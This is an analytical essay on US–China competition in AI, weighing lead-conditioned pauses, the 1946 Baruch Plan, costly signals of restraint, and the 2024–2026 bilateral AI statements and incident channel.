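*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei agreeing with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". Amodei concludes that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the lead to keep in reserve. With a nine-month lead and a three-month reserve, the United States could pause for six months. If the reserve has to be nine months, the country cannot pause at all, and widening the lead will not help if the required reserve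 grows with it.

Parrack thinks both sides are using the wrong measure. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one. If their models were equally good, the American laboratory's extra computing power might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. At that ratio, even after losing its entire lead, it could keep pace at about 53 per cent of its full speed, or rebuild a nine-month lead in ten months at full speed.

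Slowing down may also lose less time than it seems. By Parrack's account, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks.

These figures make the administration's refusal to slow down at all hard to justify, but they depend on the chip advantage lasting. They would also matter less if the first country to reach some level of AI gained a permanent advantage, because ten months might then be too long to recover.

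Bauschard raises the more basic question of what a country is supposed to lead in. The United States could have the best model while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A promise to slow down "while ahead" would need to name a measure, or the government could pick one on which it was behind.

### Widening the lead first

A lead condition gives A a reason to extend its lead before it slows down. If A wants six months for safety work and six in reserve, a nine-month lead is three months short. A may then speed up to gain them, and B is likely to respond by doing the same.

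In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls American export controls on chips a major contributor to the country's lead and wants them expanded and tightened. He also compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Chinese officials who read both passages would have little reason to see the lead as a safety margin. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window", and cites a 2025 warning that Beijing might attack American interests or move against Taiwan before the advantage became permanent.

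Companies face a similar temptation. Amodei says Anthropic can pull competitors towards safer practices more strongly when it leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Karpf (2026) is less inclined to leave that judgement to the company, noting in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is proposing a slowdown while running the company that is winning.

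B also has no good way to trigger A's promise to pause. Because the pause depends on A's lead, B can prolong it only by falling further behind, and B's own progress ends it. If A had instead promised to match B's restraint, B could get A to hold back by doing the same, and neither would fall behind.

A could fix much of this by adding a second way to keep the promise in force. It would stop its largest training runs for as long as it is six months ahead, *or* for as long as B has stopped its own and inspectors can confirm it. A could still begin alone, and B could keep the pause going as it caught up. A would still have a reason to widen its lead beforehand, so it would also have to promise not to tighten chip controls during the pause.

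### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. No country could veto punishments for violations. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working.

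Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first sign a ban, then destroy all existing weapons within three months after it took effect. Controls would follow, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto in the Security Council.

| Order | Who is exposed in the meantime |
|---|---|
| Controls first, then disarmament (American plan) | The Soviet Union, which opens its mines and laboratories and gives up its own programme while the United States still has bombs |
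| Disarmament first, then controls (Soviet plan) | The United States, which destroys its bombs before anyone can check whether the Soviet Union is building some |

Even after both steps, the Americans would have known how to build a bomb, and the Soviets would have lost the chance to learn by building one. The United States also tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

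The order of the steps may not have decided the outcome. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 and might have rejected any plan that stopped it. But the dispute over order would probably recur with AI. Washington would want to see a verified halt in China before it relaxed chip controls, while Beijing would want the chips, or at least an end to new restrictions, before it opened its data centres to inspection. Dividing the exchange into small stages would leave each side less exposed at any one time, but American researchers would still know how to build their best model, just as the Americans of 1946 would still have known how to build a bomb.

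### Reassuring the country behind

In the race model, the follower's enmity limits how much safety a leader can maintain. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the same lead allows twice as much safety. A leader therefore has a selfish reason to convince its rival that losing the race would not be a disaster.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival if AI gave it overwhelming power, and so make those countries less likely to start a war to stop it from gaining that power. The paper does not call for the United States to build AI more slowly.

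Most ordinary signals of restraint fail because the gain from dominating rivals is so large. As with the first steps discussed earlier, an aggressive leader would give up even more than a restrained one to look trustworthy, so a sacrifice that is lost whatever the leader does later doesn't show which kind of leader it is. A penalty that falls only on a leader who breaks its word can work, but it has to be at least as large as the gain from domination.

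Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty for breaking its promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change, so a rival may believe the current president and still worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would change anybody.

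Their more ambitious proposals create penalties that do not depend on reputation:

| Proposal | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The United States keeps many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and uses them remotely; that country can seize or destroy them if it breaks its promise | A dominant state might take the chips back by force, or no longer need them |
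| Active shields | Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Either side might trick the sensors, and the United States could build other weapons |
| Automatic degradation | A first strike by the United States locks or destroys some of its own key assets | A false alarm could be disastrous |

Patell and Guest concede that the US government is very unlikely to accept any of these today. The nearest precedent for an automatic penalty is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows that even an automatic penalty needs other countries to carry it out.

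The United States could take smaller steps now, such as adopting a policy against first strikes, giving Congress more say over covert action and the use of force, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. If a rival was sure the United States could and would crush it, none of these steps would convince it otherwise.

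But few rivals are that sure. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States crushed it and 20 in a preventive war. It would then prefer war only if it put the chance of being crushed above 20 per cent. If it sees a 60 per cent chance that such power is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get it and a 60 per cent chance that it would use it, the combined chance is about 22 per cent. Lowering the last figure to 50 per cent brings the combined chance down to 18 per cent. Modest steps could be enough to do that, although some carry risks. New rules for AI-derived weapons, for instance, might persuade China that the United States expects to have such weapons soon.

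## Matching US and Chinese declarations on AI

Two governments can also announce the same restraint at the same time without making either promise depend on the other. Each decides for its own reasons what it is willing to do. Their officials then agree on wording and a date for the leaders' joint announcement. Neither country has to ratify anything or admit inspectors. In the hypothetical pledge, A and B would adopt their caps on the same day, but A's cap would stay in force whatever happened to B's.

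Matching US and Chinese declarations are a form of parallel action. A shared announcement makes it harder for critics at home to complain that their country is acting alone. In an assurance game, it may be enough to bring about mutual restraint, but in a prisoner's dilemma both countries would have reason to break their word.

### The 2014 climate announcement

The usual model is the joint announcement on climate change that Presidents Obama and Xi made in Beijing in November 2014, in which neither country's pledge depended on the other's. The United States said it intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. China said it intended to peak its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and to get about 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by then.

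The pledges also differed. American emissions had to fall within 11 years, while China's could keep rising for another 16. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained that China had to do nothing in the meantime. But both governments already had reasons to do what they promised. Obama's administration had proposed limits on power plant emissions five months earlier, and China wanted to clear the coal smoke from its cities.

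Both countries put these targets into their first contributions under the Paris Agreement. The United States then left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Its emissions in 2024 were about 20 per cent below the 2005 level, too far behind to reach its 2025 target. China kept its pledge and strengthened it slightly in 2020, when Xi promised that emissions would peak before 2030. By 2024, non-fossil sources supplied close to 20 per cent of its energy, the share it had targeted for 2030.

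China's pledge was not conditional on the American one, so the first American withdrawal did not release China from it, and China carried on. But this also meant that China could not use its pledge to keep the United States from withdrawing. The pledge was probably easy for China to keep, because it was building large industries in solar panels and electric cars. The case is good evidence that parallel pledges can survive a partner's failure if each side has its own reasons to keep them, but much weaker evidence about pledges of restraint that a government would rather avoid.

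Outsiders could at least check these pledges roughly by estimating emissions from fuel statistics, though the statistics were not always accurate. In 2015 China revised its figures and revealed that in some years it had burned up to 17 per cent more coal than it had reported.

### Four statements on AI

The two governments have made four comparable sets of statements on AI since 2024:

| Summit | Promise | Do the two governments' accounts match? | Can outsiders check it? |
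|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI | On holding it, but they describe its purpose differently | Only whether officials meet |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue will continue in November, and a new channel will carry messages about AI incidents | Almost | Whether officials meet, but not whether each side reports its incidents |
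| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans stay involved in military decisions that use AI | No: China's account mentions human control of AI, but not military decisions | No |

None of the published wording releases one side if the other fails to keep its promise.

In Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's official summary echoed the American one. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. The governments had negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each would have followed it anyway. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop".

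This promise hardly needs to be conditional. If China let an AI system launch its missiles, the United States would gain little by doing the same, since a malfunction could start a war that destroyed the country. The promise is also narrow, because it covers the decision to fire but not the software that warns a president of an incoming attack. A president who has minutes to respond to a false warning is a weak safeguard. Nobody outside the two governments can inspect the systems involved.

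The statement did not lead to regular talks. The two countries had held one meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted into politics and trade. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* noted in spring 2025 that the new Trump administration had not indicated whether it would continue the talks.

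### The dialogue and the incident channel

At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement four days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He said the two countries needed to promote the development of AI and improve its governance, an aim that could cover almost anything. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower "protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, which addresses a danger from third parties and would not require either government to restrain itself.

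The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) called for a relationship of strategic stability based on "fairness and reciprocity". This summit slogan described relations as a whole and was not a matching condition, although it sounds like one. Liu, in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that the governments meant different things by stability. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

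The US and Chinese accounts were much closer in September, when Xi visited Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American version put the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese version "in November 2026". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). But the official Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The name hardly matters, but a government could also announce an agreement on a more important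 issue without its partner confirming it.

The channel is the most practical result so far, because it could stop one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

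A channel also depends on the other side answering. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The published wording does not make either side's warnings conditional on the other's, but officials who report their own accidents and never hear of any in return will probably stop reporting them. The channel would then be reciprocal in practice, without rules on what counts as a failure to report.

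### Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for the November round by saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no exchange on testing, and neither does AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which covers an interview Bessent gave the day after the meeting.

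Bessent announced a different result in that interview. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He put this in three ways, and they are not equivalent:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

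The first would cover a missile defence system that fires by itself because no person could react in time. The third would allow a general to order an attack and leave a thousand drones to choose their own targets. A Pentagon directive had already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the United States could comply with at least the weaker versions without changing anything.

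In Xinhua's account, Xi said only that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That could include weapons, but it could equally refer to a chatbot or a power grid. China may have agreed to more in private, but Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. If an autonomous Chinese drone sank a ship tomorrow, Washington could call it a breach and Beijing could answer that it had never made the promise Bessent described.

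Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding. He may be right, since neither side falls behind in AI by keeping humans involved in launching a major attack. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) found the dispute over chips no closer to a solution.

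### The case for "AI safety in parallel"

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, had argued in July that this kind of modest engagement was the right aim. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026), he writes that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. In his view, the most important decisions are those each government will make about its own developers, out of national and political self-interest, and even the leading scientists do not know how to keep more powerful AI safe. He therefore thinks it matters much more that both countries get better at building AI safely than that they do the same things.

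Talks can pass on useful methods, such as tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operators' control. Teaching a rival to test for an ability can also help the rival build it, so Sheehan would share only techniques that add far more safety than capability. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. In return, American officials could learn from China's four years of registering and testing AI models, without copying its censorship.

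Talks can also correct what each side believes about the other. A government that knows nothing about its rival's safeguards will assume there are none, and will see less reason to have its own. If a Chinese official says China takes a danger "very seriously", Sheehan expects American officials to keep asking questions until they can tell whether the Chinese have thought about it, rather than simply believe the claim.

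This is a sensible test of competence but a weaker test of intentions. A government determined to win the race might still understand the dangers well and employ excellent safety experts, so restrained and aggressive states might both pass, as in the earlier signalling example. Sheehan accepts that understanding a risk does not guarantee action, and would combine what officials learn with an analysis of the other side's interests.

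He insists that the United States should walk away if China only wants to trade safety measures for looser chip controls. He argues that safety takes sustained effort, and that a government that takes it on half-heartedly, as a concession, will do it badly. Such a trade would also reward a government for keeping its base pledge low.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, propose a stricter version of the same approach. They would rule out either side adopting a test or restraining development only because the other agreed to do so. The two sides might eventually discuss limits on releases, after building some trust. They also want the talks to exclude export controls, access to American models and China's preference for open-source AI, and they want technical experts to take part this time.

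### Where parallel action stops

Parallel action yields whatever each government would do alone. Suppose each of three measures gives both states the same benefit from each state that adopts it, and costs the state that adopts it something to carry out. If only one adopts the measure, it may also lose ground to its rival. With invented numbers, one state's results are:

| Measure | It acts alone | Both act | Only the rival acts |
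|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities (benefit 2, cost 1, no ground lost) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Wait two months before each release (benefit 2, cost 1, lost ground worth 2) | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Halt the largest training runs for a year (benefit 5, cost 4, lost ground worth 8) | −7 | 6 | 13 |

The United States and China will each test their models whatever the other does, so a promise to match adds nothing. Waiting and halting are both prisoner's dilemmas, so matching declarations would not be enough to secure either. Halting offers the largest joint gain but also the strongest temptation to cheat.

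Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants the talks to pursue more ambitious agreements, which would place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He also wants tighter chip controls, but would keep them out of the talks. So a government can refuse to ease chip controls in return for safety commitments and still accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on the other country's.

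Sheehan's objection to half-hearted concessions is also weaker against that kind of exchange. Good testing depends on people who care about the result, but a developer who resents a rule against a training run can still comply fully by not starting it. His better argument is that nobody can get a binding deal today, and that the two countries might lose the simpler cooperation as well if they try and fail. He calls binding agreements a bonus and grants that his approach "might well prove insufficient", in which case governments would have to adapt quickly.

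The two governments could prepare for reciprocal limits without bargaining yet. When their experts compare testing methods, they also learn what the other country can measure, which they would need to know for any later exchange of limits. But if both governments come to see reciprocity as permanently ruled out, they will be unprepared when a danger requires more than either will do alone.

### Views from China

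Chinese officials support the dialogue, though not as a substitute for wider rules. A bilateral arrangement leaves out most of the countries whose support Beijing wants. When a reporter asked Guo in September whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, he replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

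Some Chinese leaders have also presented safety as a condition for progress at home. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the Davos meeting in January 2025 that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence if the brakes do not work. This resembles Sheehan's idea that governments will act out of self-interest, although a government that wants safety for this reason may be planning to develop AI quickly.

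Scholars have gone further. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Yi Zeng as saying that there is no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, said that existing regional and bilateral agreements were fragmented and less effective than they should be. His Tsinghua colleague Xiao Qian has called for the US and China to build trust to address existential risks, whereas Sheehan considers trust unrealistic and unnecessary. MIRI wants an international halt and chose these quotations as encouraging signs, so they do not show how common such views are.

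Tsinghua University's centre for security and strategy (CISS) has warned that rivals could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation, which is a Chinese argument for the incident channel. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press in September that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Fudan University judged the long-term prospects for cooperation promising after the May summit.

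Other Chinese commentary is resentful. A month after the Beijing summit, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared it was losing the race. They also expected the US to tighten its controls and thought this would only make China more self-sufficient. A proposal meant to calm a rival can evidently look like weakness, which may encourage the rival to press on.

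### Conduct and fear

The statements have produced meetings between leaders and an agreement to set up a channel. There is no public sign that either government has limited a training run, delayed a model or given up a weapon because of the statements. Both countries have adopted safety measures at home, but these can't be credited to the summits. China began registering and testing models years before the dialogue, and the Trump administration signed an order on managing the risks of AI models before the talks began. These measures fit Sheehan's view that domestic decisions matter most.

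The two governments do not sound less afraid, either. In September, at the summit that produced the incident channel, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Some of this is for domestic audiences, but Trump's stated reason for resisting limits is the one that reassurance is supposed to remove.

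Better evidence would be behaviour that makes sense only if a government has become less worried. Warning the other side about one of its own accidents before the other side had noticed would be strong evidence, since a government that expected its rival to exploit the news would keep quiet. It would also be strong evidence if a government accepted a serious delay at home after learning about the other side's safeguards, particularly if officials who had cited the rival as a reason to hurry now cited those safeguards as a reason to wait. More meetings would be weak evidence, because a government that intends to keep racing can attend them too.

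Sheehan's narrower claim, that dialogue improves understanding, would be easier to test. Before a round of talks, each delegation could write down which dangers it believed the other tested for, and how. It could then compare its answers with what it learned in the talks, and later with evidence from inspectors, published rules or released models. If the delegations' predictions did not improve, the talks would not be helping either government understand its rival. Better predictions might still not reassure officials, who could discover that the other side's safeguards were worse than they had feared.

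Private records may eventually reveal more. Minutes that the American government later published show that Allen Dulles doubted the Soviet test moratorium of 1958. Until similar records on AI are published, the two governments could at least clarify what they have promised by publishing a single text of the Shenzhen understanding in both languages. That text would show whether China accepts Bessent's version and which military decisions the understanding covers. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
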